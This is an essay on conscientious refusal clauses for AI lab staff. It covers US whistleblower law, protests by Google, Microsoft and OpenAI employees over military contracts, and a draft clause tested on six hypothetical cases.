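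A non-disparagement term restricts the moral objector most, because she has nothing illegal or dangerous to report through a protected channel. DeepMind's lifetime ban had this effect. A lab that grants a right to refuse should also let people say they used it and give their moral reasons, as long as they reveal no secrets. It should write this permission into the exit agreement too, since a later contract could otherwise take it away.

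### Four cases

A company's broken promise is the hardest case to classify because only some promises are legally enforceable. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that skips a test its framework requires therefore breaks state law. A covered employee can report the violation, and any employee in California can probably refuse to help with it under section 1102.5(c). No similar law required Google to keep its pledge on weapons, which it abandoned. Misleading the public could still be a deceptive practice under federal consumer law, and the October bill would protect people who reported it. But a company that openly announces a change of policy probably hasn't deceived anyone.

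The table applies to an American engineer who has no religious objection and no refusal clause, and whose report goes to a proper authority and contains nothing classified.

| Case | If she reports it | If she refuses to take part |
|---|---|---|
| **Unlawful use:** the model helps an agency spy on Americans without a warrant the law requires | Protected in California, New York and New Jersey; also under the defence contractors' law if it applies. The federal bill would protect her everywhere | Protected in California if the use really is illegal, and in New York and New Jersey if she reasonably believes it is |
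| **Dangerous but lawful use:** a targeting model often mistakes ambulances for trucks | Protected in New York if foreign civilians count as the public, and perhaps under the defence contractors' law; probably not under SB 53. The federal bill would protect her | Protected in New York on the same condition, and possibly in New Jersey; not in California |
| **Broken company promise:** the lab drops a safeguard it had published | Protected under SB 53 if she is a covered employee and the safeguard was in the catastrophic-risk framework; otherwise only if breaking the promise was illegal or dangerous | Probably protected in California if the safeguard was in that framework; elsewhere only if the work is illegal or, in some states, dangerous |
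| **Moral disagreement:** the model works well and the war is lawful, but she thinks it is wrong to help | Not protected, because she has no wrongdoing or danger to report | Not protected by any of these laws; she would need a refusal clause |

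## What happened when AI engineers refused

Engineers who objected to lawful military contracts on moral grounds have had no refusal clause and usually no legal protection. They usually signed letters, protested or resigned. Very few refused to work on a particular project, as a refusal clause would allow, so there is much more evidence about pressure on companies than about exemptions for individuals.

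### Google in 2018

The Google staff who opposed Project Maven wanted the company to cancel it, not just to excuse them from working on it. In their open letter, quoted in In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, they also asked Google to promise that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". About 4,000 employees signed, and around a dozen resigned. In May 2018, Fortune described a wider petition in which tech workers also opposed military work at IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

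Earlier in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an air gap, a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts. The engineers carried on with their other work, so this is probably the closest that staff at a big AI company have come to selective refusal in the strict sense. Google postponed the feature and does not appear to have punished the engineers.

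Their refusal may have had a larger effect than they expected. In October 2018 Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. turntrout attributes the withdrawal to the company's new AI principles, but Google also said it lacked some of the required certifications, and the missing air gap may have been part of the problem. But Google later built an air-gapped cloud and sells it to governments, so the nine engineers only delayed the product.

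### Microsoft's headset and the Israeli contracts

In February 2019 more than a hundred Microsoft workers signed a letter asking the company to cancel a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headset for American soldiers. They were willing to build headsets for designers and gamers, but not to help make soldiers deadlier. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered that the company would not withhold technology from the institutions of elected governments. Microsoft kept the contract, and two years later the army agreed to spend up to $22 billion on the headsets. In 2025, after years of technical trouble, Microsoft handed the programme to another company, Anduril, though apparently not because of the letter.

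Google has been much harsher with staff who protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In March 2024 it dismissed a cloud engineer who had interrupted a conference in New York, shouting that he refused to build technology for genocide or surveillance. The next month staff held sit-ins at its offices in New York and California, and Google dismissed about 50 people. Google said they had disrupted the workplace, but some of them said they had only been watching.

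Google dismissed these people for what they did in the office, not for declining a task, so the dismissals are poor evidence of how it would treat an engineer who quietly asked for other work. But quieter methods did not change the contract either. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, some 5% of the lab's staff, signed a letter asking it to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. The engineer who handed out flyers in London had also helped organise a petition with several hundred signatures to restore the old ban on weapons work. According to Foxglove, Google's personnel staff gave him the strong impression that they discouraged such criticism.

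Google says Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. But Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, cites leaked training materials that list face detection and object tracking among the tools available to Israeli ministries, including the defence ministry. She also reports that the contract forbids Google and Amazon from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. If so, staff were asking Google to do something its contract already forbade.

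Hossam Nasr, who worked on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, discovered that the Israeli military was using Azure's AI tools and helped start a staff campaign against this. In October 2024 he organised a vigil on the company's campus for people killed in Gaza. He told In These Times that Microsoft dismissed him by phone the next day. In 2025 the company dismissed several more protesters, including two who interrupted its fiftieth anniversary celebrations and others who joined a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith.

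In August 2025 journalists revealed that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. The next month Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some storage and AI services but kept its other business with the Israeli defence ministry. Smith said that the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and he credited the journalists. The protesters probably contributed by keeping the subject in the news for over a year, but Microsoft acted only when it had evidence that a customer had broken its terms. By then it had fired some of the people who first raised the matter.

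### OpenAI's Pentagon contract

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day the government moved against Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and some criticised the deal in public. ChatGPT uninstalls also surged that weekend.

By Monday night OpenAI had changed the contract. According to Palazzolo, the new terms barred anyone from using its models for domestic surveillance with commercially obtained data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added that the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use the service. He later apologised for a deal he called "opportunistic and sloppy". This was the fastest concession of these cases, but customers objected at the same time as employees, so it is hard to say how much the employees achieved alone.

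Caitlin Kalinowski, who had joined in November 2024 and worked on robotics hardware, resigned on 7 March, five days after the change. Hers is a clear case of selective refusal. She wrote in a statement quoted by Oreskovic (2026) that AI "has an important role in national security", but she objected to surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and to lethal autonomy without human authorisation. She also thought that the company had not deliberated enough.

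News reports called her the head of robotics at OpenAI, but the company told The Decoder that she handled hardware and operations within the robotics division and did not lead its engineering (*OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal*, 2026). No one seems to have asked her to work on the Pentagon contract.

### Alex Turner's attempt to limit the Google deal

In January 2026, after federal agents had shot people dead in Minneapolis, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, began pressing Google to stop selling cloud services to the immigration agencies. He told three senior executives in an email that he had no problem with Google working for lawful administrations of either party. None of them replied.

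When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February, the essayist turntrout began to focus on the deal that Google was negotiating. In an essay he published later, he said he thought Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen to ten people it could not easily replace, or even to one. He was thinking of Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

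Turner collected about 250 signatures in a day or two for a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed the lines Anthropic had drawn. He then persuaded Dean and several colleagues to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic in court. The New York Times reported in March that the brief and memories of Maven had made some Pentagon officials wary of relying on Google. So the staff probably slowed the negotiations, although Google still signed six weeks later.

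In his own time, Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for the contract. It had two main limits:

- Google's AI would not help to select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack.
- It would not turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals whom nobody was already investigating.

The company could still have worked on missile defence, logistics and research. A review body of seven senior staff, two of them from the cloud division, would have advised on each contract and could have delayed it by at most ten days. Managers could have overruled the body, but AI staff would have learned of it in a yearly report.

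Turner discussed his plans with Dean over lunch on 17 March, but Dean did not take up the idea of heading the review body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him on to their subordinates, who liked the proposal but warned him that an answer would take months.

At the end of April, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to reject all classified work. They argued that harmful uses could otherwise happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to Quartz (2026). They also wanted Google to disclose its existing defence contracts and set up an ethics board that included employees. More than 18 signatories held senior posts, up to vice president. Turner also signed, although he thought a ban on all classified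 work was the wrong limit to set.

*Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes one organiser as saying there was "almost total consensus against the programme in DeepMind". The number of signatures does not support that. If 200 people were 5% of DeepMind in 2024, the lab had about 4,000 staff. Even if all 600 signatures came from DeepMind, they would represent only 15% of a lab that size. Some people were no doubt afraid to sign, and others had not heard of the letter.

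Google signed the agreement anyway. Turner found out late at night from a Signal group, and he says the company never announced it internally. The contract states that the parties do not intend the AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google cannot veto lawful uses, and it must help adjust the model's safety settings if the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a guarantee against some kinds of surveillance that Google's lacked. He cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract's text.

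Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would keep doing so. Managers also said that providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. Hassabis has defended military work by arguing that the world has become more dangerous and that nobody can take the survival of democratic values for granted.

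Turner left and was unemployed when he published his essay in July. He never asked for a personal exemption. He wrote that once Google had signed, he could not do any more work there, although his own research was not for the Pentagon.

### René Mayrhofer and Sofia Liguori

René Mayrhofer joined Google in 2017 as director of Android security and later became a principal engineer. In a farewell note of 18 May, he called himself a pacifist who would not work for armies engaged in offensive warfare, but said strictly defensive action was "somewhat different". The US Army turned down Jeremy Hinzman as a conscientious objector partly for making a similar distinction, so an American military board might not have accepted Mayrhofer either. Mayrhofer also complained that Google had given up its climate goals and that top managers made such decisions without debate.

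He agreed to stay until 31 August to hand over his projects. But he said he would immediately stop any work on AI that might fall under the Pentagon agreement, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026). He planned to do for his last few months what a refusal clause would let an engineer do permanently. Refusing was unusually easy for him because most Android security work has nothing to do with the Pentagon and he had already resigned. He is also a professor in Austria and said that, unlike many colleagues, he did not depend on Google's money, TechSpot reported.

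Sofia Liguori's work was even further from the military. She joined DeepMind in 2023 and used AI to make electricity grids more efficient. She learned more about Nimbus while on maternity leave, and when she came back in August 2025 she urged her team to act. A senior manager refused to let her raise the subject at a team meeting. She told Breese that she then posted news articles in internal channels, and that the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against "aggressive language".

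The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned on 20 October. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce its ban on disparagement against former staff who criticised it. Google kept the military contracts.

Liguori began as a selective objector but came to reject the lab's main enterprise as well as its military customers. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter, in which she wrote that AI might benefit humanity in a fantasy world, but not in this one and not with "*this type* of general purpose AI we are racing to develop". The researchers who quit AI companies in 2026 because they feared human extinction also object to the enterprise itself, though on different grounds, and an exemption from a single contract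 would not satisfy them.

It is unclear how many people have left Google over the deal. In July, Turner knew of only one other, Mayrhofer. By August, several employees had publicly given the deal as their reason for resigning, according to Axios. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites an October BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave.

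### Whether an exemption would have kept them

| Person | Work they would have accepted | Would a right to decline military work have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Kalinowski | Robotics, and national security work with legal and human controls | Perhaps, but she also objected to how OpenAI had made the decision |
| Turner | Safety research, and military sales with binding limits | Probably not, because he wanted the limits to bind the whole company |
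| Mayrhofer | Android security, and possibly defensive military work | Perhaps for longer than his notice period, but he had lost faith in the management |
| Liguori | At first, AI for electricity grids | No, because her job already had nothing to do with the military |

It isn't clear that a refusal clause would have kept any of the four at their company. They cared about what their company did, and a clause would only have changed their own work. A company that grants a clause to avoid public resignations may well get them anyway.

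But people who resign in public are a misleading sample, because an engineer who would be content with a transfer has no reason to write a farewell letter, and journalists don't hear about it if she gets one. The people a clause would help most are probably among the hundreds who signed the April letter and stayed. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now help to harm people. A clause limited to work for the Pentagon would do little for that researcher, but it would greatly help a colleague assigned to adapt the model for a classified network.

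### Whether the pressure changed anything

Staff pressure at Google succeeded against Maven in 2018 but failed against a similar contract in 2026. The company's growth is part of the explanation. Its parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025. Nearly 5% of staff signed the Maven letter, while the 2026 letter later reached around 1,000 signatures, or about 0.5% of staff.

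Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, gave the reporter other reasons. Layoffs have weakened employees throughout the industry, and organising is harder because Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. Google also had more to fear from the Pentagon in 2026, which had just labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Google's managers could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

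In each success, people outside the company objected along with employees. Academics and the press joined in over Maven, customers left OpenAI, and journalists exposed Unit 8200. The companies also gave up relatively little: one contract of modest size, some wording, and part of one customer's service. Companies can also take concessions back. Google dropped its pledge on weapons, and Senator Markey's office complained.

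Google's own ethics review may have achieved more in one case than all the letters of 2026. In February, after an internal review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, officially because it lacked resources. As turntrout points out, reviewers can stop a project when they can see it is for weapons, but they can't assess the uses when a contract allows every lawful one and the customer never tells them which it has chosen.

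These cases all involve collective pressure. None shows that excusing one person from a project changed what a company sold, and there is little reason to expect that it would. The nine engineers of 2018 came closest, but they acted together and had skills that Google needed then. A drafter should therefore not defend a refusal clause as a way to stop military AI, because that would promise staff too much and confirm management's suspicion that the clause is a disguised veto.

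### If someone else will do the work

An engineer who refuses will often hear that she achieves nothing, because somebody else will take her place. This is a good argument against believing that her refusal will save lives, but her objection is to doing the work herself, so it is a weak argument for making her do it. If a replacement is easy to find, the company also loses very little by excusing her.

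However, replacements are not always easy to find, and Turner was probably right that a few people matter far more than the rest. He also saw why they seldom act together. He thought that if several senior employees threatened to leave, Google could offer each of them a retention bonus of, say, $15 million. Once a few accepted, the others would doubt that leaving could still make a difference. Dean left in August with three other senior researchers to found a company. Pichai tried over several meetings to keep them, which suggests that a threat from Dean in April would at least have got his attention. But as turntrout notes in an update to the essay, there is no public sign that Dean left because of the Pentagon deal, so nobody knows what such a threat would have achieved.

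The Pentagon can also replace one company with another. On 1 May it named eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, and a senior official said it would never again rely on a single provider. Turner accepts that xAI would have supplied the military whatever Google did, but he argues that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might have held out for the same limits if Google had shown some independence earlier. That is possible, but the Pentagon would still have had other suppliers, even if their models were worse.

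AI agents are the newest replacement for engineers who refuse. They now write most of the code at the leading labs, so a colleague who supervises several agents may be able to take over a refuser's share in an afternoon. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was already making the kind of resistance that ended Maven harder. But the change partly helps an engineer who wants only an exemption, because a lab can hardly claim undue hardship over her absence if agents can do most of her work.

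The same technology may put her job itself at risk. A lab that does not need her for the military project may not need her for the hospital project either, and it will be less willing to negotiate about conscience with people it is about to let go. Staff who want a refusal clause therefore have a reason to press for it soon, while the labs still depend on them. Security-cleared engineers who work on a military site will probably keep bargaining power longest, because the customer has to approve whoever or whatever replaces them.

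### Who is left on the project

A more worrying objection is that exemptions remove the people with the strongest doubts from the projects that need them. If everyone with doubts about a targeting system moves to other work, the people who remain may be slower to notice that it mistakes ambulances for trucks, or less likely to complain.

Suppose 20 engineers work on a system that has a hidden fault, and eight of them have moral doubts about the system. Each doubter has a 20% chance of finding and reporting the fault, and each of the other 12 has a 5% chance. If they act independently, there is a 91% chance that at least one of them reports it. If the eight doubters leave and eight people without doubts replace them, the chance falls to 64%.

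The figures are invented, and people on one team tend to miss the same things, so the real chances would be lower in both cases. The idea that doubters look harder for faults is also only a guess. Someone who hates a project may do the minimum and avoid thinking about it. But if doubters are even slightly more vigilant, a refusal clause has a downside for people outside the company.

Hassabis has made a related case for staying involved. After failing to win DeepMind a more independent legal structure within Google, he concluded that it was better to be "at the table" when a safety question came up. Turner replies that Hassabis was at the table for the Pentagon deal, and the staff who raised ethical concerns still won no binding terms. That is strong evidence about this deal, though Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

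The objection is not decisive, because an engineer who is denied an exemption may not stay on the project as a vigilant critic. She may resign, in which case both the project and the company lose her, or she may stay and keep quiet because she needs the salary or the visa. Some critics do stay and speak. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, said publicly that he was "ashamed" of the Pentagon arrangement and was still working at DeepMind in July. But it would be unfair to make people work on something they believe to be wrong because their discomfort might be useful to others.

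A lab has better ways to look for faults. It can pay testers who have security clearance and did not build the system to examine it, and let them report directly to the directors. It can also invite a refuser to help test the system without improving it, if her conscience allows that. It should ask her about any technical concerns before she leaves the project. These measures will matter more as AI agents take over the work, because fewer people will see inside a military project.

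## A draft refusal clause tested on six cases

An AI lab could settle all five choices in a clause of about 150 words. A lawyer would have to adapt the example below to local employment law.

| Choice | Sentence of the clause | Kept from the Canadian text | Changed, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Employees may refuse to work on a contract that the company holds or seeks if the contract permits a use on the attached list. | Nobody has to oppose all military work. | A list replaces United Nations approval, because the UN does not rule on AI contracts. |
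| Participation | This covers any task that the company assigns wholly or partly for that contract, unless it would assign the same task without the contract or can show that the task has nothing to do with the listed use. | Support jobs count, as they did for soldiers. | General work on the model is left out, because the lab cannot excuse anyone from only one of its uses. |
| Claimant | Anyone the company assigns to the task, including a contractor, may claim by signing a statement that, for moral, political or religious reasons, they believe it would be seriously wrong to do it. | Bill C-440's three kinds of objection, and its cover for volunteers. | Everyone needs an objection, whereas the bill's "or" let in people who had none. |
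| Protection | The company must give them other work with the same grade, pay and prospects, or severance if accommodating all refusals would cost more than 3% of the contract's annual value. | The objector can stay. | The engineer stays in her job, not just in a country, so the clause also covers grade, pay and prospects. |
| Disclosure | They need not allege wrongdoing, but if their reasons describe a crime or a danger, the manager must pass them to the people who investigate such reports. | Objectors don't have to reveal anything. | The manager's duty is new, because a warning could otherwise disappear into a personnel file. |

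The words "or seeks" cover work done to win a contract. According to OnLabor, the air gap that nine Google engineers refused to build was work of this kind.

For the six cases, suppose that the attached list has four entries:

- choosing targets for attack
- mass surveillance
- finding people to detain or deport
- suppressing political opinions.

Employers in other fields have agreed to similar terms. Law Insider's *Common use of Conscientious Objection Clause in Contracts* quotes wording from six union agreements that lets health care staff refuse to participate directly in abortions. Law Insider's *Conscientious objections Sample Clauses* includes broader examples, several of them Dutch. One lets employees refuse "certain tasks" on serious grounds of conscience. Another requires the employer to offer similar work unless the company's circumstances reasonably prevent it.

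These broader clauses have no list of uses, which makes them simpler and avoids arguments about what to list. But some of them protect only "justified" or "founded" objections, so a manager could end up judging whether the employee's morals are correct. A list is safer for an employee whose manager disagrees with her.

### The procedure

The deadlines here are also only illustrations.

1. The engineer gives her manager the signed statement, names the task and ticks the listed use. She does this promptly after learning what the task is for, and writes down nothing classified.
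2. The manager takes her off the task by the next working day, on full pay, and she stays off it until the process ends.
3. Within ten working days, the manager either agrees or gives written reasons for refusing. If the manager misses the deadline, the lab has to accept her claim.
4. She has five working days to appeal to two people outside her management line. Staff choose one and the company chooses the other. They decide within 15 working days, and an outside arbitrator settles any tie within the same period.
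5. The lab records the use, the outcome, the reasons and the time taken. A year later it adds her grade and pay, and whether she still works there.

The slowest case therefore takes 30 working days, or six weeks. If the engineer loses her appeal, she has to do the task or resign, but the lab must not punish her for making the claim. If the lab thinks her statement is dishonest, it has to prove that to the appeal panel.

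Removing her from the task at once is probably the most important step. Bill C-440 would similarly have suspended a resister's deportation until the government decided on permanent residence, according to the House of Commons of Canada. By contrast, under the *Normen en Waarden* of TNO, a Dutch research institute that does some defence work, an ordinary staff complaint does not normally suspend the disputed decision, although the employee can ask for that. This is reasonable for a bad appraisal, which the institute can correct later, but an engineer who has spent six weeks improving a targeting system cannot take the work back.

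Full pay has a precedent in Canadian safety law. According to the public service union PSAC, federal employees who stop dangerous work must be paid until work resumes or their shift ends.

A fixed deadline matters because deadlines are otherwise usually vague. The Canadian Armed Forces require commanding officers to process objectors' applications "as expeditiously as possible", which could mean a week or a year. TNO gives its managing directors 20 working days to answer a complaint. Ten working days should be enough for a refusal, because the manager only has to compare the task with the contract and the list.

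The appeal panel resembles one in the Government of Canada's *Canada Labour Code* (1985), which lets employees refuse physically dangerous work. The employer must first investigate with the employee present and write a report. If they still disagree, one employee member and one employer member of the workplace safety committee investigate. The employer then decides, and if the employee continues to refuse, the dispute goes to a government official. A lab has no such official, so its panel should decide the dispute itself.

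The code also lets several employees with similar reports choose one person to attend the investigation for all of them, but TNO rejects group complaints. If nine engineers refuse the same contract, each should sign her own statement, but the panel could sensibly hear them together.

Another TNO practice worth copying is letting staff talk to a confidential adviser about a conscientious objection, as described in TNO's *Norms and values*. The adviser acts only with the employee's consent, so an engineer could find out what her options are before telling her manager anything.

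### Two people who object to one targeting contract

The integration engineer who connects the lab's model to a defence ministry's targeting system has an easy case. The contract permits target selection, and the lab would not have given her the task without the contract, so her manager has to find her other work.

The lab might, however, move her to an unclassified project that measures how well the model recognises vehicles in aerial photographs. The ministry may use the results to improve the system she refused to work on, and she may have no way of knowing. The clause lets her refuse again if the lab does the new project partly for the ministry, but she would first have to suspect that the ministry was involved.

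The pretraining researcher objects to the same contract, but the clause doesn't cover her refusal because the lab would train the model the same way without the contract. She could refuse only tasks added for the ministry.

Her case is the clause's biggest weakness, and an international standard supports her. UNESCO's 2017 recommendation on scientific researchers gives them a right to withdraw from projects "if their conscience so dictates". The right applies when the science undermines human welfare, dignity or human rights, or is "dual use", which usually means having both civilian and military uses. A general-purpose model that an army uses surely qualifies. Under the recommendation, employers should also protect researchers from retribution and define any exceptions "as explicitly and narrowly as possible".

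The clause's exception for general work is explicit but not narrow, because most research at an AI lab is general. The recommendation does not bind companies, however, and a lab that followed it literally would have to excuse people from almost all its work. The Next Web reported that more than 100 DeepMind employees signed an internal letter asking that none of the lab's research or models be used for weapons development or autonomous targeting. Granting that request would solve the researcher's problem, but only the company can do so, by changing what it sells.

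### One country's army but not another's

One engineer refuses to build a targeting tool for Israel's army but would build one for Ukraine's. A colleague would do the reverse. The clause lets each of them refuse, because both contracts permit target selection and it doesn't require them to object to every army. The Canadian Armed Forces would reject both objections, because their order excludes objections to a particular conflict.

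The result would be different if the clause listed customers instead of uses. A clause that named the two militaries in the DeepMind demands, Israel's and America's, would protect the first engineer but not the second. Listing uses keeps the clause neutral between them.

The case makes false claims harder to catch. A lab can discourage them by applying a refusal to every project with the same use, but that would take the first engineer off the Ukrainian work, work she thinks is right. So she should be able to limit her statement to one customer, as long as she explains the difference when she signs it.

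Prejudice is harder to handle. She may object to what the Israeli army does, or she may dislike Israelis, and a panel can't always tell which. The clause limits the harm, because she could not refuse to help an Israeli hospital schedule appointments. The lab should also require her reasons to concern the customer's conduct, and reject a statement that refers only to nationality or religion.

### Immigration enforcement

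The fourth engineer refuses to adapt the model to help immigration officers find people to deport. She can move to other work, because the list includes that use. But if the lab can show that her task helps the same agency only to find kidnapped children, she has to do it.

The Canadian text would not have helped her, because it covered only military service. A list copied from the DeepMind demands might not have helped either, since those demands concern two militaries, weapons and surveillance. Her protection depends on whether enough of her colleagues cared about immigration when the union and the company wrote the list. An engineer with a rarer objection, such as to gambling, would probably not find it on the list.

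That is unfair, because people with unusual convictions have the fewest allies when they ask for an exception. A drafter could add a weaker right, based on the Dutch clauses, for uses that aren't on the list. Any employee could ask for an exemption on grounds of conscience, and the company would have to agree if it could easily find her similar work. The union and the company should also review the list every year.

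### Safety restrictions as censorship

The lab asks the fifth engineer to train the model to turn down certain requests. She thinks some of the restrictions stop adults from discussing political questions, and she calls that censorship. If the restrictions apply to every version of the model, her claim fails, as the pretraining researcher's does, because the lab would give her the task whoever its customers were.

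She would win if the lab asked her to build a version for a government that wanted to keep its citizens from reading criticism of it. OnLabor recounts that Google worked secretly on Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, until employees made it public. Many people who objected to Dragonfly would probably disagree with this engineer about safety rules, but the fourth entry on the list would protect all of them if they refused that kind of work.

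If the entry covered only "lawful speech", a government could get around it by banning the speech first. "Political opinions" avoids that problem but is vague. If a social network hired the lab to remove racist abuse, an engineer could claim that some of the abuse was political opinion. The panel would have to decide, and its members' own politics could influence them.

A drafter can test for neutrality by reversing the politics of a case and checking whether the result changes. The result is the same for the two engineers who disagree about Israel and Ukraine. The pretraining researcher and the censorship objector probably vote differently too, and both lose because their work is general. If the lab made an exception for the researcher because managers sympathised with her, it would have to make one for the censorship objector.

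The list is more likely to be biased than the rest of the clause. Without its fourth entry, it would mainly cover the concerns of people who distrust armies, police and border agencies. Before adopting a list, the union should ask some employees who disagree with its campaign what they would refuse to build.

### The only person who can fix it

The sixth engineer has refused to work on a targeting system that soldiers already use. Someone then discovers a security flaw in it that could let an enemy read the soldiers' positions. The engineer wrote the code, and nobody else understands it well enough to repair it in time.

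The clause as drafted lets her refuse the repair. The lab could offer severance if the cost rose above the cap, but paying her to leave would not fix the flaw. The clause therefore needs an exception, and the other rules offer two models. The health care agreements suspend the right to refuse in an emergency, when the patient's needs come first. The Canada Labour Code forbids a refusal that puts another person's life, health or safety "directly in danger". A sixth sentence could read:

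> If nobody else can remove a direct danger to a person's life, health or safety in time, the employee must do only what removes it, for no more than ten working days.

With this sentence, she has to repair the flaw but not improve the system in any other way. The exception would not apply if the ministry could safely switch the system off, or if she could explain the repair to a colleague in time. A missed deadline or a lost contract would not count as a danger.

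It is still a lot to require of her, because her repair keeps in use a system she thinks nobody should use. The exception is also easy to apply too broadly during a war, when almost any fault in a military system may endanger a soldier. A lab with only one expert has usually chosen not to train a second. It should have to start training a replacement as soon as she gives notice, and it should not be able to use the exception twice for the same system.

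### Signs that the clause is failing

A clause can seem sound and still protect nobody, so the lab and the union should review the records every year, though most warning signs also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody claims | Few contracts permit a listed use | Staff are afraid, or don't know about the clause | An anonymous survey of people who wanted to refuse but did not |
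| The lab grants no claims | The claims concerned general work or unlisted uses | Managers reject claims automatically, or the clause is too narrow | The reasons for each rejection |
| Mostly senior staff succeed | They get more of the military work | Managers accommodate only people they fear losing | Success rates by grade |
| Refusers leave within a year | They had already lost faith in the company | The lab gave them dull work or blocked their promotion | Their pay, grade and computing power before and after |
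| One system has repeated emergencies | It has unusually serious faults | The lab never trained a second expert | When the training started |

The reasons for rejection also suggest what to fix. If most claims fail because the use isn't listed, the list is probably too short. If most fail because the work is general, the lab may be hiding customer work inside its main training runs, or the clause may be of little use to researchers.

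Suppose 12 people refuse work in a lab where 10% of staff normally leave each year. If refusers were no more likely to leave than anyone else, there would still be a 34% chance that at least two of them left within a year, so two departures are very weak evidence that refusers leave more often. The chance of four or more would be under 3%, so if that many left, the union should ask what happened to them.

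Refusers who left can best say whether the lab pushed them out, but a lifetime ban on criticism, like the one IBTimes UK reported at DeepMind, could stop them from telling anyone. The exit agreement should allow them to speak to the union about how the lab treated them, and the union should contact each of them after they leave.
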